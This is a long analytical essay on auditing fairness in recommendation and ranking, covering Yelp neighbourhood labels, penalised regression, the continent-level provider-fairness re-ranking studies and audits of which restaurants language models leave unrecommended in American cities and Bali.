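Even perfectly drawn neighbourhood boundaries classify restaurants by who lives nearby, not by who owns them. Suppose a ranking lowers the exposure of Black-owned restaurants by 0.05 in every neighbourhood. If half of the restaurants in Black neighbourhoods are Black-owned, compared with 5% elsewhere, the gap in average exposure between the two areas is (0.50 − 0.05) × 0.05, or 0.0225, which is less than half of the 0.05 that each Black-owned restaurant loses.

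Labels for the owners themselves are hard to get. In *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments*, Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues (2021) observe that fairness measures for rankings typically assume everyone's group is known, when it rarely is. They therefore label a sample, favouring items near the top of the list, where mistakes matter most. The weight at rank r on a list of length R is roughly proportional to log(R/r). On a list of 300, the weights for ranks 1, 10 and 100 are in the ratio 5.7 to 3.4 to 1.1.

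To correct for this uneven sampling, they divide each sampled item's contribution by its chance of selection. A restaurant with an exposure of 0.29 and a 50% chance of selection counts as 0.58, because it also stands in for restaurants that the sample missed. An auditor could then ask perhaps 60 of the 329 Chicago restaurants who owns them. The method assumes that the answers are correct and that there are only two groups, so it handles missing labels but not doubtful ones. Yelp's "Black-owned" tag has both problems, because a restaurant without the tag may still have a Black owner.

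### What to use instead

The simplest alternative to yes-or-no labels is to put the percentages in the regression. The coefficient then describes the effect of, for example, a ten-point increase in the percentage of white residents, and the regression treats areas with 42% and 43% white residents as almost the same. A squared term or a flexible curve would allow for a relationship that rises and then falls, which was one of the researchers' concerns. Curves need more data than lines, so a single city might have enough for one or two curves but not seven. If a label is unavoidable, the auditor can repeat the analysis at many thresholds and publish all the results.

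Percentages can cause separation too, for example if every hotspot is in a zip code where more than 60% of adults have degrees. Penalised logistic regression is the usual remedy. David Firth's version adds a term to the log-likelihood:

$$\ell^*(\beta) = \ell(\beta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det I(\beta)$$

The matrix I measures how much information the data provide about the coefficients. As a coefficient goes to infinity, the information falls to zero and its logarithm to minus infinity, so the best fit has a finite coefficient. With a single 0/1 label, this is the same as adding half a restaurant to each cell of the two-by-two table. In the invented city, the odds ratio falls from 2.7 million to 165.

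That figure still treats 300 restaurants as independent. At the zip-code level, five of the ten educated areas have a hotspot and none of the other five do. The penalised odds ratio is 11, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 250, and an exact test gives a p-value of 0.10. In the clustered regression, the same coefficient was almost 20 standard errors from zero.

In penalised regression with clustered data, whether a coefficient is significant can depend on the formula used for its standard error. *Overstuffed sandwiches and separation anxiety* (Afiaz and Rahman, 2026) illustrates this with ten patients, chosen for the purpose from a trial of treatments for toenail infection. Only two were in one of the treatment groups, and neither had a moderate or severe infection at any visit. The penalised coefficient was −3.16, but its p-value ranged from 0.014 to 0.310 across thirteen published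 standard-error formulas, and it was significant under four of them. A city with ten zip codes, two of them labelled, would present the same problem.

The penalty can also distort the results. *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (2017) finds that it often gives smaller estimates and narrower intervals than even very sceptical assumptions would. *Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath, 2020) shows that it can even produce a significant coefficient with the wrong sign. Reporting the penalised estimate is still much better than reporting 15.7, provided the raw counts appear next to it.

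Another easy check is to rerun the regression leaving out one zip code at a time. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) notes that the coefficient on a label found in only one cluster can't be estimated without that cluster. If a city's result disappears or changes greatly when one zip code is left out, the result is a finding about that zip code.

Spatial scan tests avoid preset boundaries. The auditor draws circles around each restaurant, taking in its 10, 20 or 50 nearest neighbours, and compares the mean exposure inside each circle with the mean outside. The circle with the most extreme difference is the candidate. The auditor then shuffles the exposures among the restaurants' locations 999 times and repeats the whole search each time. If nine of the shuffled maps contain a circle at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is 0.01. Because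 every shuffled map gets the same search, the p-value already accounts for the number of circles tried.

This is probably the best starting point for someone worried about particular neighbourhoods, because the auditor finds the places that lose exposure before looking at who lives there. But the auditor has to remove the effects of ratings and distance from the centre first, or the test may only pick out the suburbs. The test will also exaggerate the gap in the circle it finds, as any search for the worst case does. The map has to include unlisted restaurants, with an exposure of zero.

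### When a yes-or-no label is reasonable

Sometimes an audit should use a threshold because a policy does. American bank regulators classify a census tract as low- or moderate-income if its median family income is below 80% of the surrounding area's. If a city used that threshold to decide which restaurants get a subsidy, an auditor studying how restaurants in the subsidised areas rank on Yelp should use it too. Using a threshold set by law also prevents the auditor from trying several and keeping the one that gives the most dramatic result.

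A label is also harmless when areas fall into two groups with almost none in between. The auditor can show this by reporting how many restaurants are in areas within a few percentage points of the threshold. Singhal and colleagues do not report that number, and no law or policy treats a Chicago zip code differently once it is 42.4% white.

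## Two regions or many: recommended items by continent of origin

A yes-or-no label can also merge groups that have little in common. Three researchers in Barcelona and Cagliari studied where recommended films and books come from, first with two groups of countries and then with up to six continents. They kept the ratings and recommenders the same, so the results show how much the number of groups matters. One set of film lists looks fair with two groups, but it gives Asia three times its target share and Oceania about an eighth of its target share.

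### The United States against the rest

Gómez, Boratto and Salamó (2021), in *Disparate Impact in Item Recommendation*, used two public datasets: MovieLens-1M, with a million ratings of 3,600 films, and Book-Crossing, with 356,000 ratings of 14,137 books. They put every item made at least partly in the United States in one group and everything else in the other. The second group had 30% of the films but 23% of the film ratings, and 12% of the books but 8% of the book ratings. Users liked these items as much as American ones, with the films averaging 3.61 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for American films.

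The researchers gave each user a list of 20 items from each of seven recommenders. MostPop recommends the items with the most ratings, and RandomGuess picks at random. UserKNN looks for similar users, and ItemKNN looks for similar items. BPR, BiasedMF and SVD++ describe every user and item with a few numbers learned from the ratings and recommend the items whose numbers best match the user's.

They then compared each group's share of the recommendations, and its share of the exposure, with a target:

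$$\Delta V(G) = \text{share of recommendations}(G) - \text{target}(G)$$

$$\Delta E(G) = \text{share of exposure}(G) - \text{target}(G)$$

The target is the group's share of the input data, counted either in items or in ratings. Exposure uses the standard log discount, but here it is measured as a share of the list's total rather than as a mean per item. Two foreign films on a list of 20 are 10% of the recommendations wherever they rank, but they get 23% of the exposure in the top two places and 6.5% in the bottom two.

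MostPop under-represented foreign films, the smaller group, by 10.9 points relative to their share of ratings, and BPR did so by 3.4 points, but BiasedMF over-represented them by 16.1 points. For books, MostPop, BiasedMF and SVD++ each under-represented the smaller group by 8.4 points, its entire share of ratings.

Gómez and colleagues concluded that BiasedMF and SVD++ can help a minority unless the imbalance in the data is too severe. But they trained these two models for only one pass on the book data, compared with 20 and 10 passes respectively on the film data. Poor training could explain the difference in results just as well.

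### Swapping items until the shares match

To correct the gaps, the researchers reordered the lists after the recommender had finished. The procedure starts with 150 candidates per user, and the top 20 form the list.

1. For each user, find the lowest-ranked item on the list from the over-represented group, and the highest-ranked item off the list from the under-represented group.
2. Subtract the second item's predicted relevance from the first's. This is the loss from swapping them.
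3. Make the swap with the smallest loss among all users, then work out that user's next possible swap.
4. Repeat until the under-represented group has its target share of recommendations.
5. Swap items within the lists in the same way, moving the under-represented group up until it has its target share of exposure.

Suppose the last American film on Ana's list has a predicted rating of 4.2 and her best unlisted foreign film has 4.1, while the same two films for Ben have ratings of 4.5 and 3.7. Swapping them lowers the predicted rating by 0.1 for Ana and 0.8 for Ben, so Ana's swap comes first. If her next swap lowers it by 0.4, that also comes before Ben's. The changes go to the users who are predicted to mind least, and Ben's list may stay entirely American.

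The target therefore applies to all lists together. Zehlike and colleagues describe a stricter rule that requires proportional shares in every prefix of a ranking (the top two, the top three and so on). That rule would be unworkable for small regions. Asia, for example, has 2.3% of the film ratings, which amounts to about half a film on a list of 20.

### What happened inside the minority

In *Provider Fairness Across Continents in Collaborative Recommender Systems*, Gómez, Boratto and Salamó (2022) divided the same items by continent and checked the effect of the two-group correction. The table gives each continent's percentage of film recommendations, calculated from the paper's published gaps. The targets are shares of ratings.

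| Continent | Target | MostPop, original | MostPop, corrected | BiasedMF, original | BiasedMF, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 0.54 |
| Asia | 2.34 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 13.10 | 7.02 |
| Europe | 19.46 | 10.53 | 18.84 | 26.20 | 16.24 |
| North America | 76.59 | 88.10 | 78.96 | 59.31 | 75.99 |
| Oceania | 1.28 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| South America | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

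Under MostPop, the correction took 9.1 points from North America and gave 8.3 of them to Europe. Asia gained 0.05 points. Out of about 120,800 recommendations, Asia's target would be roughly 2,800, but it got about 70.

In BiasedMF's corrected lists, the five continents outside North America together have 24.0% of the recommendations, close to their combined target of 23.4%, but only because the deviations of individual continents partly cancel out. Asia is 4.7 points over its target, and Europe, which was over its target before the correction, is now 3.2 points under.

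Under MostPop, Europe's share of book recommendations rose from 0.01% to 8.00%, the entire quota for books from outside the United States. Oceania and South America stayed at zero. Their combined target was only about 60 of 208,000 recommendations, so the Asian films are the more serious case.

A coarser grouping can never reveal more disparity than a finer one by this kind of measure. If every small region r belongs to one larger group, the group's gap is the sum of its regions' gaps, and

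$$\left|\sum_r \Delta_r\right| \le \sum_r |\Delta_r|$$

For BiasedMF's corrected films, the absolute gaps add up to 1.2 points with two groups (North America and the rest) and 9.9 points with six. But some of the increase from finer grouping may be noise, so a larger total does not by itself prove a larger problem.

### A target for every continent

The 2022 version of the procedure gives each continent its own target. It replaces listed items from continents above their targets with items from continents below theirs, again starting with the smallest losses. For BPR, BiasedMF and SVD++, it brought every continent's share of film recommendations within 0.05 points of its target.

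It did much less for Asian films under the other personalised methods and MostPop. Asia's share ended at 0.50% under ItemKNN, 0.35% under UserKNN and 0.04% under MostPop, where it was slightly lower than after the two-group correction. This is probably because the procedure can only choose from each user's 150 candidates, and a list of the 150 most-rated films contains hardly any Asian ones. Changing the target cannot fix this without a longer candidate list.

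Exposure sometimes got worse too. Under MostPop, Europe's share of film exposure was 0.4 percentage points short after the two-group correction and 3.9 points short after the continent-level correction. Shortfalls were similar under UserKNN and ItemKNN. European films appeared on the lists in the right numbers but ranked too low. The continent-level procedure lists possible swaps once instead of updating them after each swap, so it may have run out of swaps.

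Co-productions complicate this further because they belong to several continents, and the procedure adds up the gaps of all the continents involved. Under MostPop, Asia starts 2.3 points below its target and North America 11.5 points above, so a film made in both counts as over-represented by 9.2 points. The procedure would treat it as a candidate for removal, although Asia has almost no other films on the lists.

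### The cost in accuracy

Gómez and colleagues measured accuracy with normalised DCG, which divides a list's DCG by the highest possible value. An item counted as relevant if it was among the most recent 20% of the user's ratings, which the researchers had kept out of the training data.

| Recommender | Films, before | Films, after | Books, before | Books, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MostPop | 0.1109 | 0.1069 | 0.0089 | 0.0088 |
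| UserKNN | 0.1247 | 0.1227 | 0.0053 | 0.0047 |
| ItemKNN | 0.1199 | 0.1177 | 0.0075 | 0.0070 |
| BPR | 0.1395 | 0.1381 | 0.0054 | 0.0048 |
| BiasedMF | 0.0588 | 0.0659 | 0.0103 | 0.0105 |
| SVD++ | 0.0684 | 0.0753 | 0.0103 | 0.0101 |

(These are the results with ratings-based targets. The table leaves out RandomGuess, whose score on the books appears in the paper as 890 billion, although the maximum is 1.)

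The researchers call the loss of accuracy negligible, which is reasonable for films. BPR, the most accurate method, lost 1%, or 4% with targets based on the number of items. For books, BPR and UserKNN lost about 11%, but their scores were already so low that the lists were of little use. BiasedMF and SVD++ became more accurate on films because they had been recommending too few American ones, and the fairness correction added more.

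The test also favours the status quo, because it scores a list by how well it predicts what people went on to rate, and users are unlikely to rate an Asian film that no website has ever shown them. The true loss to users could be larger or smaller than these figures, and only an experiment with real users would settle it. The researchers ran no significance tests.

### Targets taken from the past

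The second target uses ratings as the measure of merit. Ratings are subject to the same feedback loop as clicks, so this target can preserve a past imbalance. South America made 0.25% of the films but received 0.03% of the ratings. A system that meets the second target would therefore recommend South American films about an eighth as often as one that meets the first.

Counting items avoids the loop but ignores merit, so a region could raise its target by producing more films that nobody wants to watch. The similar average ratings are some evidence that foreign films deserved more exposure than they got, but the people who seek out foreign films may be the ones most likely to enjoy them. The researchers sensibly published results for both targets.

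### When a continent has nine films

South America's 0.25% amounts to about nine films. In the book data, its share is one or two books with a few dozen ratings. Adding one popular novel could double its target, so the target is too noisy to justify fine adjustments.

A small gap can also hide complete exclusion. Under MostPop, after the two-group correction, South America's gap is only −0.03 points and Europe's is −0.62, but South America gets none of its target share, while Europe gets 97% of its own.

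Researchers in other areas have tried to limit the noise. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025), which tests a classifier on online comments that mention several religions, uses a weighted measure of disparity to reduce the influence of rare combinations. *MESD* (2026), a measure of how stable a model's explanations are for different groups, uses a form of partial pooling. As with the adjusted city gaps, these methods may make it harder to see a small group that really is doing badly.

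### Countries inside continents

Continents are also coarse categories. The researchers chose them over countries in 2022 because the films came from more than 60 countries, most with tiny shares. Gómez, Contreras and colleagues (2024) found in *Bringing Equity to Coarse and Fine-Grained Provider Groups in Recommender Systems* that the United States had 94% of the ratings for North American films and that, in a new song dataset, the United Kingdom had 78% of the ratings for European songs.

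Rerunning the continent procedure raised the sum of absolute gaps across all countries from 47.4 to 54.7 points for films recommended by BPR, and from 41.9 to 46.1 for UserKNN. The sum fell for the other two recommenders. Correcting the distribution between continents can therefore make the distribution between countries worse.

The paper's new method fills each list of ten with items from the least represented countries first, up to each country's quota. It fills any remaining places using only the continent quotas, and then by predicted relevance. For films, BPR's total fell to 16.6 points and its accuracy rose by a third. For songs, its total fell from 57.5 to 6.2, but its accuracy, which the paper describes as slightly smaller, dropped by 21%.

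The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage. In 2022, the continent procedure removed nearly all of BPR's continent gaps for films, but in the 2024 tests it only reduced them from 15.0 points to 14.6. The later tests used shorter lists, a random split of the data and different software, and the paper does not say which of these caused the weaker result.

### Who sees which region

A region's items can also be recommended the right amount in total but to the wrong users, as in the earlier example of the job website. *Enhancing recommender systems with provider fairness through preference distribution awareness* (Gómez, Contreras and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets a target for each pair of user continent and item continent. In a dataset of online courses, SVD++ with the continent procedure gave European courses 2.7 points more than their overall target, but recommended them to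 European learners 0.6 points less than the target for that pair.

These paired targets can't all be met. European readers gave 7.1% of the book ratings but received 10.0% of the recommendations, because every user gets a list of the same length however many books they have rated. Reordering the lists cannot change either share. Given the published tables, the absolute gaps for books must add up to at least 6.3 points. The paper reports an overall disparity of around 6% for its own method, so if it adds up the gaps in the same way, the method has done about as well as any could. Comparing shares separately for users from each continent would remove this artefact.

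### Groups that overlap

Origin is only one way to divide items. *Managing multi-facet bias in collaborative filtering recommender systems* (2023) corrects for continent and popularity together, and *MOReGIn* (2024) creates a separate bucket for each genre-continent pair.

A list can be fair on each attribute separately and still be unfair to combinations of attributes. If it shows only cheap restaurants downtown and only expensive ones in the suburbs, both areas and both price levels can get their fair share of exposure while expensive downtown restaurants and cheap suburban ones get none. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) notes that fairness for every combination can control fairness for each attribute, but the reverse is not always true.

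With G overlapping groups, there can be 2^G combinations, so eight groups can produce 256. Ling and Ziani (2026), in *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups*, studied this problem for the users of a system that continually learns from their ratings. They prove that a system that ignores groups never stops losing value if some group's favourite items differ from the overall favourites. If two-thirds of users want one item and the rest want another, a system that shows everyone the same item loses a third of the possible value at every visit.

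A separate model for each combination eventually learns what its users like, but it learns slowly when it has few users. According to the lower bound, a group that visits a hundredth as often as another can, in the worst case, lose at least ten times as much per visit. Pooling data from overlapping groups speeds up learning, but the model can settle on the wrong answer.

Ling and Ziani compared these approaches over 200,000 simulated visits. With data based on eight Goodreads book clubs, the better of two pooling methods beat separate models. With board-game ratings in nine themes, separate models generally did as well or better. This contrast came partly from the simulation design, because the researchers averaged clubs' tastes to represent people in several book clubs but estimated board-game tastes separately for each combination. Pooling works when a combination resembles the groups it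 belongs to, and there is no way to know in advance whether it does. For future work, they suggest a hybrid that starts with pooled data and switches to a separate model once a combination has enough users.

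## Restaurants recommended by language models in 304 neighbourhoods

Language models such as ChatGPT usually name only a handful of restaurants when someone asks where to eat. Yelp users can scroll down to a restaurant ranked 300th, but a restaurant that a language model leaves out gets no exposure from that answer, and the user cannot tell that it was left out. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, measured how many restaurants are left out and where they are.

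The audit covers 304 neighbourhoods in five American cities: Houston (88), Chicago (77), New York (71), San Francisco (42) and Boston (26). It uses 320 fictional users, one for each combination of eight age groups, five income bands, two sexes and four relationships to the neighbourhood, from local resident to tourist. The latest version of the paper tests GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two newer models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In each of two experiments, every model answered once for each user in each neighbourhood, for a total of 972,800 queries.

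In the open-ended experiment, the prompt described the user, gave the neighbourhood's name and coordinates with a radius of 5 km, and asked for ten restaurants. In the other experiment, the prompt also listed 100 real venues, drawn at random from those within 5 km, and the model had to pick ten of them.

### Counting the venues that nobody is shown

The main outcome is the invisibility rate, the share of real venues in an area that a model never recommends to anyone:

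$$\text{invisibility rate} = \frac{\text{venues recommended to none of the 320 users}}{\text{all venues in the reference set}}$$

The reference set is every food venue within 5 km in the open-ended experiment, and the 100 candidates in the other.

The invisibility rate needs no position discount, so it avoids disputes about how fast attention falls with rank. But it records only whether a restaurant is ever recommended, not how often. With 320 lists of ten, each model fills 3,200 places per neighbourhood. Suppose one model spreads them evenly over 60 of the 100 candidate restaurants, about 53 places each. Another gives ten restaurants 315 places each and 50 others one place each. Both have an invisibility rate of 40%, although the second model almost never recommends those 50 restaurants. Counting each restaurant's recommendations would distinguish the two models.

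The rate also depends on how many questions the auditor asks, because an extra query can only lower it. All 320 users asked in the same words, and none mentioned a cuisine or an occasion. Real users do mention these things, so some restaurants counted as invisible in the audit would turn up when someone asked for Ethiopian food or a table for twelve.

### Ten names from memory

In the open-ended experiment, 31.1% of the names matched no real venue nearby, and the models never mentioned 94.2% of the real ones.

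Chen and colleagues call the unmatched names hallucinations, but some may be real restaurants. They count a name as real only if their database has a venue with a very similar name near enough to the neighbourhood's centre. A restaurant that has closed, changed its name or never entered the database is therefore counted as a hallucination. The researchers sensibly repeated the matching with Yelp's listings added, but Yelp probably misses many of the same obscure places.

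An audit of restaurants in Bali, *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026), shows how much this can matter. It checked every unmatched name from four AI systems. Initially, about 20% of the mentions had no match. More than a third of those were other names for venues already in the database, and only one name, mentioned ten times, was probably invented. The Bali systems could search the web, so they were less likely to invent names. The American figure surely includes more invented names than the Bali one, but it is still an upper limit.

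The 31.1% is also a share of distinct names, so a restaurant recommended many times counts only once. If a model gave each of 320 users the same nine real restaurants and a different imaginary tenth, 320 of the 329 distinct names, or 97%, would be imaginary, though only one recommendation in ten would be false.

Another reason to interpret the 94.2% cautiously is that the open-ended rate partly measures how many restaurants an area has. A 5 km radius in a big city can contain thousands of food venues. If it contains 1,000 and a model picks ten at random for each of the 320 users, about 4% of the venues will never be recommended. If it contains 4,000, that share rises to 45%, even though the choice is still random.

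### A hundred real venues to choose from

The candidate set removes that problem because it includes exactly 100 venues for every neighbourhood. It also nearly eliminates invented venues, as expected when the model only has to copy names from a list. But the models never chose 41.5% of the candidates.

Random choice would leave almost none unseen. Each venue has a 90% chance of missing any one list of ten, so its chance of missing all 320 is

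$$0.9^{320} \approx 2 \times 10^{-15}$$

A model that gave everyone the same ten venues would have an invisibility rate of 90%. The observed rate is 41.5%, which means that the lists for 320 people of different ages, incomes and origins together cover about as many venues as eight random lists would.

Users don't want restaurant recommendations chosen at random. The candidates include coffee shops and other places that sell food, but the prompt asks for restaurants, so a model may have good reason to leave some of them out.

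The order of the candidates may matter too. Pitenin cites earlier work in which the order of the options swayed language models' recommendations. Chen and colleagues drew each neighbourhood's candidates once, with a fixed random seed, and do not mention reshuffling them between users. If all 320 users' prompts listed the venues in the same order, those in unfavourable positions would have been at a disadvantage every time. Reshuffling the list for each user would show how much of the 41.5% comes from the order.

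The researchers distinguish an epistemic failure, where the model lacks information about local venues, from an allocative one, where it has the information but still omits some venues. They conclude that the failure is allocative because the omissions persist in the experiment even when the model has a verified list.

That goes further than the experiment supports. The model was given each venue's name and address, but no menu, price or rating. If its training data contained nothing about a noodle shop, it had little basis for recommending the shop, so the omission could still be due to missing information. Models do seem to use better information when it is available. In a hotel experiment that Pitenin describes, twelve models were given the guest rating and price of each option, and a top rating raised a hotel's chance of selection by 31.6 percentage points. Adding a line about food, price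 and quality to each of the 100 candidates would test the two explanations much better.

### The same omissions in five models

All five models omitted the same 18.8% of candidates. If each had omitted 41.5% independently, the overlap would be 0.415 to the fifth power, or 1.2%. Unequal rates with the same average would make it smaller. The actual overlap is therefore at least 15 times as large as expected under independence.

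Nearly half of the venues that a typical model omits (18.8/41.5 = 45%) are also missing from all the other models' recommendations, so a different model often doesn't help a restaurant owner. If omissions were independent, this share would be 3%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the overlap to shared patterns of visibility in the models' training text. This is the most likely explanation, but two others could contribute. The models may all reasonably classify some candidates, such as doughnut counters, as not being restaurants. And if they all received the candidates in the same order, they may all have neglected the same part of the list.

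### Newer models and web search

An earlier version of the paper covered only GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Comparing its averages with those in the latest version gives a rough idea of how the newer models perform.

| | Three older models | All five models | Implied average of the two newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names with no match | 36.8% | 31.1% | 23% |
| Real venues never mentioned | 96.8% | 94.2% | 90% |
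| Candidates never chosen | 47.5% | 41.5% | 33% |

The last column assumes that the older models' average stayed the same, which is only roughly true because Gemini 2.5 also replaced Gemini 2.0. The newer models seem to invent fewer venues and choose from a wider range. But if these estimates are close, the newer models still never mention nine in ten venues when they aren't given a list.

The researchers also ran GPT-6 Luna with web search to test whether searching makes it invent fewer restaurants but leave out more real ones. This trade-off is plausible because search results are mostly real places but tend to come from a few popular guides. The Bali audit fits this pattern, since its four systems all searched the web, invented almost nothing and never recommended 85.6% of venues. But the audit didn't test them without search, so it can't show that searching narrowed their recommendations.

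### Which neighbourhoods lose out

To find out where these problems are worst, Chen and colleagues ran pooled regressions with city and model fixed effects. The data cover the 286 neighbourhoods with complete information, each counted once per model. The table gives the change in each rate, in percentage points, for a neighbourhood one standard deviation higher on a variable ("n.s." means not significant at the 5% level).

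| Neighbourhood variable | Names with no match | Venues never mentioned | Candidates never chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to food venues | −9.8 | −0.9 | −0.7 (n.s.) |
| Yelp reviews per venue | −2.9 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| Residents with a degree | −5.3 | −0.1 (n.s.) | +0.9 |
| Median household income | +4.4 | −0.1 (n.s.) | +0.2 (n.s.) |
| Population density | −1.3 | −0.5 | +1.9 |
| Workers who walk to work | +1.8 | −0.1 (n.s.) | +0.8 |
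| Mix of incomes | −0.1 (n.s.) | +0.3 | 0.0 (n.s.) |
| Number of food venues | not included | +5.2 | included, not reported |

These variables are continuous, which is a clear improvement on the yes-or-no labels in the Yelp audit.

The number of venues in a neighbourhood has by far the strongest association with open-ended invisibility, mostly because of arithmetic. A model that names 100 real restaurants misses 90% of the venues in a neighbourhood with 1,000 and 97.5% in one with 4,000.

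The number of Yelp reviews is the most consistent predictor. Areas whose restaurants have more reviews do better on all three outcomes. The coefficient for never being chosen in the candidate experiment is 1.6 points, four times the 0.4 points for never being mentioned in open-ended recommendations. The relative gain in visibility is larger in the open-ended case, at 7% compared with about 3%, because only 5.8% of venues are visible there, compared with 58.5% in the candidate experiment.

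Dense neighbourhoods have slightly lower invisibility when the model answers from memory, but higher invisibility when it chooses from a list. The difference between the two density coefficients is more than seven times its standard error, if we treat the experiments as independent. Perhaps a sample from a dense district is more likely to include a few famous places that fill most of the recommendation lists. The coefficient for visits to food venues goes from −0.9 to −0.7 and loses statistical significance, but this change is well within sampling error.

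These estimates are probably less precise than they appear. The 1,430 observations come from only 286 neighbourhoods, each measured once for each of five models, and the published tables show no clustering of standard errors. In the worst case, where the five models' errors are identical, the true standard errors would be about 2.2 times as large. The candidate-set results for reviews and density would then remain statistically significant, but those for education and walking would not.

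### Does the income result hold in every city?

Income has no significant link with invisibility in either experiment. For the candidate set, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.6 to +0.9 percentage points per standard deviation of income, so the average effect is close to zero if the standard errors are right.

The paper reports one income coefficient for all five cities and no city-by-city estimates, so it is unknown whether the coefficient would be close to zero in each city. Its supplement maps each neighbourhood's invisibility as a deviation from the city's average, separately for each model. The maps show clear variation within cities, but they don't show income, and no table relates invisibility to income within each city.

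The pooled interval does not rule out a local effect. Suppose invisibility fell by 5 points per standard deviation of income in Boston and was unrelated to income everywhere else. Boston has 26 of the 304 neighbourhoods, so if income varies equally within each city, the pooled coefficient would be about −0.4, well inside the interval. Opposite effects of 2 points in Chicago and Houston would almost cancel out.

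The slope for income may differ between cities. Chen and colleagues report that the rate of unmatched names follows a different geographical pattern in each city. In New York it is lowest in Manhattan, in Houston it rises from the centre outwards, in Chicago it broadly follows the divide between the North Side and the poorer South and West Sides, and in San Francisco it is more scattered. If invisibility varies as much, a single slope will describe some of these cities badly. Interaction terms between income and city would be easy to add, although Boston's 26 neighbourhoods are too few for a precise estimate with this many controls.

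The controls also narrow the meaning of the null result. The regression compares richer and poorer neighbourhoods whose restaurants have equally many reviews and visits, and whose residents are equally educated. If restaurants in poor areas have fewer reviews, the resulting harm is included in the coefficient for reviews instead of the one for income. For example, a neighbourhood half a standard deviation lower on reviews would have 0.8 points more invisibility, and the income coefficient would include none of that difference.

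Income is positively associated with the rate of unmatched names, with a coefficient of +4.4. The paper's suggested explanation is that rich, walkable areas have more niche restaurants that leave few traces online. But education has a coefficient of −5.3 and usually rises with income. A neighbourhood one standard deviation higher on both has a predicted rate 0.9 points lower, so the income coefficient does not mean that models serve affluent areas worse.

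None of the regressions includes race, so they can't show whether restaurants in Black or Hispanic neighbourhoods are more likely to be invisible, either on average or in any one city.

### Neighbourhoods that share their restaurants

The 5 km radius is the largest obstacle to finding a local disparity. The census variables describe the neighbourhood, but the restaurants come from a circle of 79 square kilometres around its centre. San Francisco, which the audit divides into 42 neighbourhoods, has a land area of only about 121 square kilometres. Two circles whose centres are 2 km apart share 75% of their area, so neighbouring districts with very different residents draw on largely the same restaurants.

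Suppose models never choose 60% of the restaurants in one poor neighbourhood of 3 square kilometres, compared with 40% everywhere around it. If restaurants are evenly spread, the neighbourhood's measured invisibility rate will be

$$\frac{3}{79}\times 60\% + \frac{76}{79}\times 40\% \approx 40.8\%$$

A gap of 20 points shrinks to less than one point. The blurring is weaker where poor neighbourhoods adjoin other poor neighbourhoods, as on Chicago's South Side, because the whole circle is then similarly poor. It is worst for a small poor district surrounded by richer ones, and a null result for income provides very little evidence about such a place.

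A 5 km radius is reasonable for describing where a resident might go to eat, but it is poorly suited to finding out which places lose customers. An auditor could learn this from the candidate experiment without any new queries, by using each candidate's address to assign it to a neighbourhood and comparing how often the models choose candidates from each neighbourhood.

### Who is asking

A restaurant also counts as visible if the models recommend it only to one kind of user. In the three-model version of the audit, Chen and colleagues compared the recommendations different users got from the same 100 candidates. The venues recommended to users with incomes above $200,000 had a 106% higher average transaction and 38% fewer visitors than those recommended to users with incomes under $25,000. The models recommended more expensive places, with a more mixed clientele, to tourists than to residents.

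Some of this is helpful, since people on low incomes may want cheap restaurants. But no user had mentioned price, so that preference was a guess. A restaurant could get a fair number of recommendations overall and still never be recommended to a poor user, as in the example of the job website that showed its best-paid jobs only to men.

The researchers also estimated what would happen to businesses if a tenth of dining decisions followed the models' advice. For each venue, they took the difference between its share of recommendations and its real share of visits:

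$$\Delta\text{visits}_i = 0.1 \times \left(s_i^{\text{model}} - s_i^{\text{real}}\right) \times \text{all visits in the area}$$

In the three-model version, independent restaurants gained an average of about $12,100 a year each, while each McDonald's lost about $41,400. This suggests that models don't simply favour restaurants that are already popular.

The simulation can't show whether a neighbourhood as a whole gains or loses diners. Both sets of shares add up to one within each neighbourhood, so the changes in visits there always add up to zero. If a model sent everyone downtown, outlying neighbourhoods would lose visits, but the formula would still give a net change of zero for each of them.

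### A census of restaurants in Bali

Pitenin asked the same question about two tourist areas in Bali, Canggu and Ubud. The strength of his study is its list of venues. Google's search interface returns at most 20 places per request, so whenever a search of one area returned exactly 20, his program split that area into four and searched each part. The final list has 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars, including some he added after an AI system mentioned them.

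ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity then answered 96 questions from travellers such as remote workers, couples and families with children. Over a week, their 2,208 answers contained 9,791 recommendations but covered only 689 different venues. The other 85.6% of venues never appeared, and neither did 72.6% of venues with at least 50 Google ratings. Spreading the same number of recommendations at random would have left about 13% of venues without a recommendation.

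Pitenin finds that visibility among the recommended venues is not winner-take-all, because the most popular one received 1.9% of recommendations. The Gini index among these venues is 0.67, but it rises to 0.95 when venues with no recommendations are counted as zeros.

In both audits, a venue's number of reviews mattered more than its rating. In the American candidate sets, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of Yelp reviews multiplied a venue's odds of ever being chosen by 1.39, compared with 1.02 for a one-standard-deviation increase in star rating. In Bali, the odds of appearing in an answer rose by a factor of 1.64 with the number of reviews and had no significant link with the rating. Having its own website was associated with 1.92 times the odds. Ratings mattered only for which of the recommended venues came first.

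This is a stronger form of the feedback loop from clicks and reviews, since a venue with few reviews may get no exposure at all. The loop can also maintain exposure for permanently closed venues, which the systems recommended 93 times, presumably because old reviews and articles stay online.

Norly, which sells review-management and AI-visibility tools to hospitality businesses, funded and conducted the study, and it stands to gain from the finding that reviews and websites matter. Pitenin discloses this, registered the analysis plan in advance and reports results that don't help the company, such as finding no benefit from a listing on Foursquare, a database of places. The associations don't prove that building a website would help, because well-run restaurants are more likely to have one.

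In a preliminary analysis, a Foursquare listing seemed to multiply a venue's odds of recommendation by 1.70. This estimate was too high because name-matching errors were more common among unlisted venues. After Pitenin corrected the errors, the figure was 0.84 and not significant. Any audit that matches names could have a similar problem, including the American regressions if matching works worse in some neighbourhoods than in others.

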